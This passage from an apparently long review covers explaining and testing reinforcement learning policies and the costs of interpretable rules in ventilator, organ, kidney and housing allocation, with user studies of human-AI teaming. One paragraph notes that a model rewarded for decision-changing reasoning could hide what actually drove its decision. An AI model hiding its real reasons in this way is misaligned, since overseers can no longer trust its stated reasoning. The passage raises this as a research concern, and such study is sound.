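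The 29 participants in a study predicted the agent's next move better with the path-based explanations than with none, but they couldn't reliably detect invented facts. In interviews, some said they liked explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy at least as much as ones that did, because another agent might have behaved that way. Newer language models may invent less than GPT-4, but the tree can still misdescribe the network, and readers can't tell from a fluent explanation whether it has. The annotated tests also used hand-programmed agents, whose real reasons the researchers knew, so the results don't show how well the method explains a neural policy.

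### Checking an explanation by changing something

Rudin's objection that a simpler model must be wrong somewhere applies to the warehouse rules and the rescue tree, but not to an explanation that only reports what the network does in one situation. If an engineer changes one travel time to 12 minutes, reruns the network and finds that it now recommends sending B, then "with a travel time of 12 minutes, the policy would have sent B" is exactly true.

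Most explanations fall between these extremes, and the best way to test them is to intervene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Observers can judge the first from records, while the second, stricter kind requires evidence that changing the stated reasons would change the action.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, showed why the stricter kind matters. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the game *Breakout*, where players bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, the maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall, which seems to show that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting around the tunnel changed in strength, even though a tunnel is equally useful wherever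 it is.

Atrey and colleagues found that saliency maps changed even when the meaning of the scene didn't. They found the reverse problem in *Amidar*, a maze game, where changing the displayed score made the agent play worse, to very different degrees, but hardly changed the maps. They also collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and only three had any further experimental support.

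Intervention has since become a common way to test explanations. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, in which researchers disturb the features or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the policy's performance falls. This test compares explanation methods fairly only if each method is allowed to mark the same number of features or moments.

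Shefin and colleagues tested their influence scores more carefully. Within the same episode, they forced an agent to take a bad action once when the scores indicated that a teammate was vulnerable and once when they didn't. The teammate stayed unstable longer after the first intervention in 54.5% to 82.4% of comparisons, depending on the setting. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the scores were informative in some settings and only slightly informative in others.

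Some newer methods make intervention part of training. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) fits a simplified causal model that must respond to changes as the original system does. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether to intervene. It compares their decisions after complete reasoning, shortened reasoning and meaningless filler. In one version of the training, a correct decision receives a 30% bonus if completing the reasoning changed the decision. This rewards reasoning that affects the decision, but not necessarily honest reasoning, since a model could delay its decision until the last sentence and still leave out what drove it.

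Interventions can also mislead if they create impossible situations. Atrey and colleagues note that blurring part of a game screen produces an image the game would never show. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know how an ambulance policy would respond to a closed bridge has to change every travel time that depends on the bridge. If the engineer changes only one, the policy could respond strangely, in a way that reveals nothing about its normal behaviour.

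### Why this crew and not that one?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. As *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) puts it, quoting an earlier author, every "why" question has an implicit "rather than". A dispatcher who asks why crew A should go north could mean several things:

- **Why A rather than nobody?** Sending A raises the expected return from −30 to −20.
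- **Why A rather than both crews?** Sending both would lower it to −31.
- **Why A rather than B?** There is no reason, because sending B alone also gives −20.

The last answer is the most useful if the dispatcher has a local reason to keep A where it is, because it shows that B can go instead.

Several methods answer questions about how teams of agents behave. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why agents don't take a suggested action by comparing the current situation with those in which they do. In one example, two vehicles have to remove an obstacle together, and one version of the explanation includes the need to cooperate while another omits it. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) handles questions about whole plans. In a study of simulated search and rescue, Boggess and colleagues found that people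 predicted agents' behaviour better with explanations that included the other agents than with explanations of each agent separately.

The contrast itself may not help much, though. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study with a single agent in a maze. Participants did not do significantly better with an explanation of only the differences from a familiar policy than with a full explanation, even when the contrastive explanation was much shorter. A dispatcher probably benefits more from learning that B is an acceptable substitute than from how this is worded.

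An agency can give only some of these answers during a shift because others take too long to compute. According to *MACIE* (2025), exact Shapley values require testing all $2^N$ combinations of $N$ agents. The table assumes 1,000 episodes for each combination, or 1,000 sampled comparisons per agent, as in the study by Heuillet and colleagues. It also assumes 100 simulated futures for each swap between crews.

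| Method | What it can tell an operator | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Each agent's average contribution | 32,000 episodes | About 1 billion episodes |
| Sampled Shapley values | The same, approximately | 10,000 episodes | 40,000 episodes |
| Failure tracing | Where a failure probably began | 20 directed pairs | 380 directed pairs |
| Swapping two crews' orders | Why this crew and not that one | 1,000 simulations | 19,000 simulations |
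| Changing one input | What would change the recommendation | One rerun | One rerun |

Heuillet and colleagues took about ten hours to run 10,000 episodes on a desktop processor. At that speed, computing Shapley values for 20 agents would take 40 hours with sampling and about 120 years with the exact method. Shapley values are therefore too slow to compute for live decisions, but they are suited to periodic reviews.

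The questions a dispatcher is most likely to ask take much less computation. The table counts every possible swap, but testing a single swap takes only 100 simulations, plus 100 of the recommended plan. The Nashville planner makes a decision in 0.22 seconds, so a dispatcher could mark A as unavailable and get a new plan almost at once. When each crew has a separate policy, this works only if B's observation includes the change to A. Finding the smallest change that would alter a recommendation takes longer, because the search may have to try many combinations of inputs.

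This is probably the best argument for keeping a black box. The simulator provides the answers about outcomes, so an agency with a readable tree would need the same simulations to find out whether crew B could replace crew A. But in Nashville, the networks' whole advantage over tree search was 5 to 13 seconds per response, so the effect of swapping one crew for another may often be too small for 100 simulations to detect. In those cases, the explanation would be that the choice between the two crews hardly matters.

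Investigating a bad outcome is harder, because investigators need to know what would have happened in one particular case. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides credit among the individual actions of a single episode. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) also separates an action's effect on later events from its effect on other agents.

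Triantafyllou and colleagues simulate a case in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. The treatment fails. They estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of ventilation. About 54% of this effect came through the patient's condition and 46% through what the AI and the clinician would have done next. If the clinician could not have predicted the AI's later responses, the researchers suggest that the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for that decision.

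Records alone can't establish that figure. Different causal models can fit the same records yet give different answers about what would have happened, so the method needs an assumption about how chance affects events. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. The exact calculation also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so it is manageable for one clinician and one AI but not for a city's ambulance fleet.

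## What have interpretable rules cost in allocating ventilators, organs and housing?

The studies of ventilators, organs and housing all use one central planner. None trains a team of agents with deep reinforcement learning, so they can't show what happens when several readable policies have to coordinate. They are still relevant because they use records of real patients, organs and people without homes. Where they measured the loss in performance from using a readable rule, it was usually smaller than the loss from choosing a bad one.

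### Ventilators in a simulated shortage

In spring 2020, three hospitals in the Bronx put 807 Covid-19 patients on ventilators, and 543 of them died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, though they had as many as 253 in use at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues used the hospitals' records to simulate what would have happened with fewer ventilators.

Fifteen of the 26 US states with triage guidelines use the SOFA score, which rises as more of a patient's organs fail. New York's rules, written in 2015 with hurricanes and influenza in mind, apply only once ventilators run out. A new patient who scores above 11 doesn't get one, and neither does a patient who scores 0. Patients who score 1 to 7 have priority over those who score 8 to 11. Doctors reassess everyone after 48 and 120 hours, and those who are very ill or not improving can lose their ventilator to someone with higher priority.

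The researchers' method produced a simpler rule. It denies a ventilator to new patients who score 11 or more and withdraws it from patients who score 10 or more at reassessment. To find these cut-offs, the researchers modelled one patient at a time, with a penalty of 100 for a death and 1 for a survival. They raised the penalty by 10% for each further period on the ventilator to account for other patients who need it.

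They then ran 100 simulated epidemics for each rule. With 180 ventilators, the results were:

| Rule | Mean deaths | Deaths caused by the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Simple tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted optimum | 568.5 | 25.5 |

Replacing the state's rules with the optimum would save 14.4 lives. The tree saves 8.8 of them, or about 61%, and the other 5.6 are lost because the policy is kept readable. Those 5.6 deaths are 1% of all deaths but amount to 22% more deaths from the shortage than under the optimum, so the loss can seem negligible or serious depending on the comparison.

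The "optimum" is the best policy only for the researchers' own model, which describes a patient by SOFA score and whether that score is rising or falling. That policy amounts to a table with an entry for each score and trend at each decision, which a reader with enough time could check. The study therefore compares a very short rule with a longer one, not with a neural network. A better tree of the same size may also exist.

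New York's ventilator rules are easy to read, but they did barely better than first come, first served. They did worse than a lottery at choosing which new patients to refuse. More than 40% of those refused would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% if patients had been refused at random. Choosing the wrong readable rule led to more deaths (8.8) than requiring the rule to be readable (5.6).

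### How far to trust the death counts

The simulation assumes that 99% of patients who are refused a ventilator die, though the doctors who advised the team thought 90% to 95% was reasonable. Under the 99% assumption, a refusal adds 0.99 deaths on average if the patient would have survived with a ventilator, and none if the patient would have died anyway. Lowering the assumption to 90% should therefore shrink every gap by about 9%. Requiring a readable policy would then add 5.1 deaths instead of 5.6, and the tree would still achieve 61% of the possible gain.

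Using the same death rate for everyone is harder to defend. Patients with low scores are presumably more likely to survive without a ventilator than patients with high scores. First come, first served denies ventilators to more of these healthier patients than the tree does, so the simulation probably exaggerates the tree's advantage.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also built and tested the rules on the same 807 patients, all from one hospital system in the first months of the pandemic. They say that anyone facing a different disease would have to retrain the model. That would take data that nobody has at the start of an outbreak.

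### Which facts a triage rule may use

Age and existing illness are the most contested inputs in ventilator allocation. Diabetes, for example, is more common in communities that have long had worse access to care, so refusing ventilators to people with diabetes would penalise those communities again.

The researchers built one tree that could also use age and another that could use age, weight and a list of illnesses. With 180 ventilators, about 234 patients on average were refused one under the tree with age, compared with 192 under the SOFA tree, and more patients died. The tree with the full list did about as well as the SOFA tree. In this simulation, leaving out the contested facts did not increase deaths.

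That result may not hold with more data, because each added fact leaves fewer patients in each category and makes the estimates less accurate. The paper also suggests that age may be a poor predictor of death from Covid-19, but this is hard to reconcile with its own records, in which survivors were about six years younger on average than those who died.

Every rule was more reliable after 48 hours than on arrival at identifying patients who wouldn't benefit from a ventilator. Giving more people a ventilator and withdrawing it sooner from those who don't respond would therefore be more efficient. Ethicists generally treat withdrawing a ventilator and refusing one as morally equivalent, but the staff who have to withdraw it may not feel that way.

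### Hearts and the value of waiting

Many organ allocation systems give each patient points for factors such as urgency and waiting time, and offer the organ first to the patient with the highest total. The United States allocates lungs this way and is considering it for hearts. For now, it sorts heart patients into tiers by urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranks patients within each tier by who has waited longest.

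*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) tested a score with an explicit goal. Like the British liver score, this score is the patient's expected survival with the organ minus expected survival without it. The simplest policy gives each heart to the patient with the highest score.

This greedy policy ignores future arrivals. Suppose a type O heart arrives that would add 10 years for a type AB patient or 9 years for a type O patient. The greedy policy gives it to the AB patient. The next heart is type A, which the O patient can't accept but which would have added 9 years for the AB patient. The greedy policy gains 10 years in total, while giving the first heart to the O patient and the second to the AB patient would have gained 18.

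A "potential" is a learned correction for this. In the 2025 study it is a set of four numbers, one for each blood type, which the policy adds to the patient's score. In the example, a bonus of two years for type O would change the first decision. The researchers chose the four numbers by simulating the first three months of 2019 and tested them on the other nine. The corrected policy gained 31 more life years a month than the greedy one, about 1.6%, and did better in eight of the nine months.

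Much simpler changes to the existing system achieved far more. In the first three months of 2019, allocation by tiers gained an average of 1,017 life years a month, and the greedy policy gained 1,533. The researchers kept the tiers, but ranked patients within each tier by predicted gain and ruled out transplants that the model predicted would shorten a patient's life. That version gained 1,449 life years a month, which closes about 84% of the difference.

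### Four numbers against a neural network

*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, February 2026) compared readable corrections to the score that ranks patients with neural ones. The program first computed, with full hindsight, which patient should have received each heart, then adjusted the correction until the score tended to rank that patient first. The linear version used blood type and region, while the largest neural version used 34 inputs, including who else was on the waiting list.

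| Policy | Life years gained per month |
|---|---|
| Current tiers | 1,422 |
| Linear points score | 2,354 |
| Predicted gain alone (greedy) | 3,280 |
| Greedy with best linear correction | 3,297 |
| Greedy with neural correction, blood type only | 3,298 |
| Greedy with neural correction, 34 inputs | 3,302 |
| Perfect hindsight | 3,475 |

The linear correction yielded about five fewer life years a month than the best neural one, a difference of less than 0.2%. The loss from using a readable rule may be even smaller. A network whose only input is blood type can produce only four outputs, so anyone could print it as a table of four numbers, which would yield 3,298 life years a month.

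The points score did much worse because it uses factors such as urgency and waiting time but leaves out predicted survival. This omission loses 926 life years a month compared with the greedy policy. The choice of factors seems to matter far more here than whether the formula is simple enough to read.

However, these totals should be discounted heavily. The simulator counts life years with the same kind of survival predictions that the greedy policy maximises, so the policy is partly scored on its own objective. The predictions are also weak. In the 2025 study, the model of survival after a transplant ranked pairs of patients correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two simulators also give different totals for April 2019, with the greedy policy gaining 1,926 life years in one and 3,119 in the other. Comparing life years also puts the current tiers at a disadvantage,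 because their main purpose is to prevent deaths on the waiting list.

The policy in the 2025 study is also only partly readable. Its four blood-type numbers are easy to publish, but the survival model it relies on uses 120 facts about the patient and donor. A doctor could explain why a type O patient got a bonus, but would struggle to explain why the model expects that patient to gain nine years.

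No policy treated the blood types equally. Type O patients had the lowest transplant rates and the highest risk of dying while waiting, partly because they can accept only type O hearts. The points score greatly favoured type AB, at the expense of types A and B. The learned corrections were more even across those three groups, but type O patients remained at a disadvantage.

### Choosing what the policy should achieve

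Life years are only one possible goal. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to choose between pairs of outcomes for the whole heart transplant system. One option might add life years while the other gave more transplants to people from poor areas. The researchers used each person's roughly 40 answers to calculate how much weight that person put on six goals. On average, life years received 37% of the weight and survival on the waiting list 28%. Transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups received about 10% each.

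A neural policy trained on this weighted goal reached 95% of what perfect hindsight would achieve, compared with 92% for the greedy policy and 66% for the current tiers. Under the neural policy, the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities was 66.2%, compared with 60.8% under the greedy policy, and the average gain in life years was only slightly lower.

The policy is opaque, but its designers did not set the weights in its objective by themselves. Twenty-six academics helped, though they aren't a good stand-in for patients or the public. The published comparison doesn't include an interpretable policy trained on the same objective, so it doesn't show how much worse, if at all, such a policy would perform.

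### Kidneys and the cases that rules leave to people

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in an official order, and the kidney deteriorates while one hospital after another declines it. Coordinators can place a kidney faster by abandoning the order, but this skips patients with higher priority. Earlier research also found socioeconomic differences in who receives kidneys placed this way.

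Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system that recommends when to abandon the order. It estimates $p$, the probability that one of the first 100 patients on the list will get the kidney. Keeping to the order costs 1 if none of them does, and abandoning it costs $\beta$ if one of them would have. The expected costs are $1-p$ and $\beta p$, so the official order is the better choice when

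$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. For a kidney with a 60% chance, keeping to the order has an expected loss of 0.4 and abandoning it 0.3, so the system would abandon the order.

Two readable models make the estimates: a decision tree and a list of 80 rules taken from a large collection of trees. Each leaf and rule has a 99% confidence interval for $p$, and a model makes a recommendation only if the whole interval is on one side of two-thirds. For example, an interval of 3% to 7% leads to a recommendation to abandon the order, but 56% to 79% leads to no recommendation because it includes two-thirds.

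The system acts if the two models agree, or if only one of them makes a recommendation. If neither does, or if they conflict, it defers the case to a person. In the tests, XGBoost, a black-box method that adds up the outputs of many trees, stood in for that person. The results for 21,574 test kidneys were:

| Type of case | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of readable rules | Accuracy of XGBoost | Extra cost of errors |
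|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 4.8% |
| Only the tree recommends | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% | 28.0% |
| Only the rule list recommends | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 20.0% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% | – |
| All, with XGBoost deciding deferred cases | 100% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 9.1% |

Readable rules decided 93.5% of the cases, and the penalty for the combined system's errors was 9.1% higher than if XGBoost had decided every case. Simpler methods did worse. The decision tree alone was right in 78.8% of cases, and a rule using only the standard kidney quality score in about 73.9%.

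The hardest cases were kidneys for which only one readable model made a recommendation, and the system decided these instead of deferring them. The readable models did worst on these kidneys, and XGBoost did worse on them than on the deferred ones. An agency could defer them too. Readable rules would then decide 79% of cases, and the loss from using those rules would fall to between 3% and 4% if XGBoost handled the rest. No people took part in the test, so it is unknown how well a person would handle the deferred cases. Many of the unclear cases are kidneys of middling quality, which may be no easier for a coordinator to decide than for the models.

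### What the readable kidney rules revealed

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with hospitals' past decisions, which may have been wrong. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the recommendations with the medical literature. It advised keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for review and considering the opposite action for eight.

Six of those eight concern donors with acute kidney injury. One rule abandons the official order for kidneys with a good quality score if the donor's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is very high. Recent studies suggest that many such kidneys work about as well as others after a transplant, so the rule may reflect a habit of refusing good kidneys. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, the possible mistake was visible because the rule was readable. But no panel of doctors has confirmed the agent's advice,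 and 113 rules are a lot to review by hand.

Reading the rules also shows that one of them applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never help with a new one. The researchers mixed data from 2016 to 2019 with data from 2023 to 2025 and split the donors at random, so the test doesn't show how well the system would predict a later year. This matters because the share of kidneys placed within the first 100 positions fell from 72% in the earlier period to 58% in the later one.

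The potential benefit is also uncertain, because flagging a kidney for faster placement doesn't find it a recipient, and the system doesn't determine where a flagged kidney should go. Among 2,738 discarded kidneys in the test set with reasonable quality scores, the system flagged 1,920 and XGBoost flagged 2,079. The paper treats these as transplants that patients could have received.

### Housing queues

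Many American communities have allocated housing by applying cut-offs to a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. People who score 8 or more have priority for permanent supportive housing, which combines a home with services. Those who score 4 to 7 qualify for a short-term rent subsidy, and those below 4 receive only basic services. The rule is easy to explain, but its cut-offs don't reflect who benefits from which kind of help or how many homes become available. In 2020 OrgCode, which developed the score, called for new approaches.

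Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, kept the idea of eligibility rules but learned them from records of homeless young people. The method has three steps:

1. A small decision tree sorts people into queues, so that the people in each queue would benefit similarly from each kind of help.
2. An optimiser decides which kinds of help each queue is eligible for, subject to limits on waiting times and unfairness.
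3. When a home becomes free, it goes to whoever has waited longest in the eligible queues.

The second step fixes a flaw in the old cut-offs, which could let a queue grow indefinitely. This happens if, for example, ten people a week become eligible only for supportive housing but only four of those homes become free. The optimiser rejects any set of eligibility rules that would cause this.

In simulations, the learned rules kept waits as short as first come, first served did. They also raised the rate at which people left homelessness by 7% for Black people and 15% for those under 17. These gains show how much a better interpretable rule can add, but they don't measure how much performance is lost by requiring rules to be interpretable.

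Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, come closer to measuring that. Their policy gives each kind of help a price that reflects its scarcity, and puts each person in the queue where the expected outcome minus the price is highest. Suppose the figures for two people are:

| | Supportive housing (price 25) | Rent subsidy (price 10) | Services only (price 0) |
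|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of leaving homelessness | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Ana's chance minus the price | 55 | **60** | 50 |
| Ben's chance of leaving homelessness | 75% | 45% | 20% |
| Ben's chance minus the price | **50** | 35 | 20 |

Ana would do slightly better than Ben in supportive housing, but Ben gets it because his alternatives are much worse. A caseworker could explain this to both of them.

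Tang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical assumptions, this rule does as well in the long run as the best policy of any kind. In principle, then, any loss would come from the model that estimates each person's chances, not from the simple final step. That model could itself be readable or opaque. Using data from Los Angeles, they estimate that the policy would improve the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year.

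They also explain that they didn't design a policy that responds to the current state of the whole system because nobody in Los Angeles systematically tracks the information it would need. A multi-agent policy that took the current state as input would face the same obstacle, however well it did in a simulator.

### Fair shares or fair results

Both housing studies rely on past decisions, so they have to estimate what would have happened if people had received a different kind of help. The estimates are reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the result. Caseworkers meet people in person and don't always follow the score, so they may act on things that aren't in the records.

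Standards of fairness can also conflict. In Los Angeles, people of different races receive housing at equal rates, but Black people who move into supportive housing return to homelessness more often than others. The system therefore meets a standard of equal access but not one of equal results. Giving one group more of the scarce housing might even out the results but would make access unequal. Tang and colleagues can enforce either standard by adjusting the prices for each group, and they report that this barely reduces the number of people who leave homelessness. However, Ana and Ben could then face different prices because of their race, which some people would consider unfair in itself and which might not survive a legal challenge.

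The old cut-offs gave priority to the most vulnerable people, whereas the learned policies, which are designed to maximise exits from homelessness, favour those whom housing would help most. Someone with severe problems whose chances of leaving homelessness are poor in any kind of housing could therefore lose a place they would have had under the old rule.

Officials have to decide how many exits from homelessness they would give up for a rule that their staff can explain, and many find it hard to state such priorities in the abstract. To help them decide, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed a method in which a housing agency chooses between pairs of policies that differ in fairness, efficiency and interpretability.

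## Do operators make better decisions when they understand the recommendation?

The ventilator, organ and housing simulations assume that operators follow every recommendation, but real operators can reject them. A readable rule that performs slightly worse in a simulator could still lead to better decisions if it helps operators notice its mistakes.

To make better decisions, a dispatcher must first understand the policy, which can be tested by asking them to predict its recommendations after reading it. Reading the policy may also make them trust it more, but that helps only if the policy deserves trust. The agency needs dispatchers to override correctly, rejecting bad recommendations and accepting good ones. Even then, the final test is whether callers get help sooner than they would from the dispatcher or the policy alone.

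Research on readable policies often doesn't test whether understanding a policy improves people's decisions. Boggess and colleagues found that their summaries and explanations helped people answer questions about teams of trained agents, but they didn't test the effect on decisions. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents readable programs for choosing scheduling rules, leaves studies with people to future work.

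### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, measuring separately how well people understood a model and whether they overrode it. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the formula's weights, while others saw only its predictions. For almost all the apartments, everyone saw the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

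People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box, even though following them would have helped. On ordinary apartments, the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a serious error. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the bathroom weight adjusted that prediction less than participants who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

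Information overload is the likely reason. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown the formula then corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments.

A dispatch display could use both ideas, and neither requires a readable policy. It could warn dispatchers when the pattern of calls is unlike anything in the simulator, or ask for their choice before showing the policy's. But dispatchers might study a formula more carefully than the participants did, since the participants weren't experts and faced no consequences for wrong answers.

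### Partners that people trust

People may refuse to use a system they dislike, however well it performs. Tec and colleagues cite survey evidence that clinicians favour models that let them share decisions and account for errors, even if those models perform modestly worse. But how much people like a system can be only weakly related to how well they perform when using it.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two computer partners, without telling them which was which. The partners were SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, and Other-Play, a deep reinforcement learning agent whose training is meant to help it work with unfamiliar partners.

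Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot on all seven questions that asked which partner was better, including on trust and reliability. On most of the questions where ratings varied with experience, experienced players rated Other-Play more than a standard deviation lower than novices did. Three people scored 24 out of 25 with Other-Play, and all three still strongly preferred SmartBot.

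Nobody saw SmartBot's rules during the games, so the study shows that people like a partner whose behaviour makes sense to them, not that they benefit from a policy they can read.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 241 people, qualifies the result. It found that agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to partners simply because they are learned. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time. The score that a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted the person's rating of the agent (a correlation of 0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random).

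Obvious blunders seemed to matter a lot. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses made after the partner played a card, 43% were about a card already known to be unplayable.

This is a problem for allocation, where good moves can look like blunders too. Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining the moves to people in advance. In an ambulance service, training agents to avoid them could lead dispatchers to rate the system more highly but lengthen response times.

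Ratings are also a poor way to find out whether trust is deserved. In what they call a test of trust calibration, Qian and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of game clips, one showing the original policy and the other its readable copy, and to rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. Trust is well calibrated only if it matches how reliable the agent is, and similar ratings would show only that the copy looks as trustworthy as the original.

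### Reading a teammate's decision tree

Two studies did show people a teammate's actual policy. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), the teammate was a robot in the building game Minecraft that gathered materials while a person built a house. The researchers wrote its policy by hand as small decision trees with four leaves each, and the robot followed the same policy regardless of what participants were shown.

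In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about it. Sometimes they had no explanation, sometimes they saw a short phrase about what the robot was doing, and sometimes they saw the robot's trees. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the robot's decisions, but only the trees helped them predict what it would do next.

Another 30 people then built houses with the robot against the clock. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without them. Participants still rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees.

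Understanding and trust rose while performance stayed the same or fell. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations distracted participants from building, and that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do. The researchers divided participants into novices and experts after seeing how the building times clustered, so that split is less reliable than it looks. The result still suggests that an experienced dispatcher on a busy shift may do better without a decision tree on the screen.

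Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, came closer to comparing readable policies with black boxes. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups, in two different kitchens. Ten people had a neural network as a partner. The other forty started with a tree that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, and these forty were in four equal groups:

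- one group could see the tree between rounds;
- one group never saw it;
- one group could edit it between rounds;
- one group saw it after the computer had retrained it on their play.

People who could see the tree did not perform measurably better than people who had the same tree hidden from them. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the trees had only two or three leaves, so they were about as easy to read as a policy can be.

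In the larger kitchen, people who edited their partner's decision tree scored higher than those who only looked at it. Participants who already knew about decision trees improved more from round to round. The editing wasn't timed, which suggests that it suits supervisors who revise a policy between shifts more than it suits a dispatcher with a call waiting.

The neural partner did significantly better than every version of the tree in the smaller kitchen, and better than all but the tree that people could edit in the larger one. The network was a much stronger player to begin with. In simulated games with the partners they had trained with, the trees scored 22% less than the network in one kitchen and 42% less in the other. The researchers also trained the two kinds of partner differently, so the study can't show how people would do with a tree and a network of equal skill.

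In the larger kitchen, even the network scored lower in simulation (295) than a simple handwritten strategy in which the cooks passed ingredients to each other (408).

### One rule instead of a whole policy

People seem to do better with a small amount of well-chosen information. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) gave participants a single rule, or tip, that a computer had derived from a neural policy. Participants ran a virtual kitchen, assigning tasks to three workers with different skills. Sometimes the best choice was to leave a worker idle until a more suitable task came up, much as the evolved ambulance rules gained most from holding crews back.

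A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Let $\pi_H$ be the way a person already plays, estimated from records of past games, and let $\pi_H \oplus \rho$ be the same behaviour with tip $\rho$ replacing the person's choice whenever its condition holds. The best tip is

$$\rho^* = \arg\max_{\rho} R(\pi_H \oplus \rho)$$

where $R$ is the expected return. The researchers approximated this with a neural policy that had learned the same task. The formula favours a rule that corrects a costly habit over one that describes the network well, so it leaves out everything that people already do right.

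In randomised experiments, people with the tip did significantly better than people with no tip or with tips from simpler methods. As they gained experience, they also found improvements that the tip didn't mention. These gains are relative to other people, so they don't show that a person with a tip does better than the network would alone.

### Deciding in a hurry

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, in which 35 emergency clinicians from six health systems had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each clinician worked through 12 simulated cases, some without AI support, some with a display that summarised the patient's information, and some with both the summary and a recommendation. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made some of them wrong.

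The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support, and they took no longer. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but results with and without the recommendation did not differ significantly either, so we can't conclude that the recommendation made the difference. Some clinicians liked having a check on their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

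Time pressure changes how people use advice, and the effect seems to depend on whether they see the advice before or after making their own choice. Mastrianni and colleagues describe earlier experiments with non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants a prediction at the start, and those with more time were more likely to move away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed a recommendation only after participants had made a first choice, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both cases, people with less time tended to stay with what came first, which was the prediction in one study and their own choice in the other.

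Asking dispatchers for a first guess protects against blindly following a bad recommendation, but a hurried dispatcher may then stick to a bad guess of their own. Guessing first may also take time. Swaroop and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people answered faster and about as accurately when the recommendation came first.

### When overriding helps

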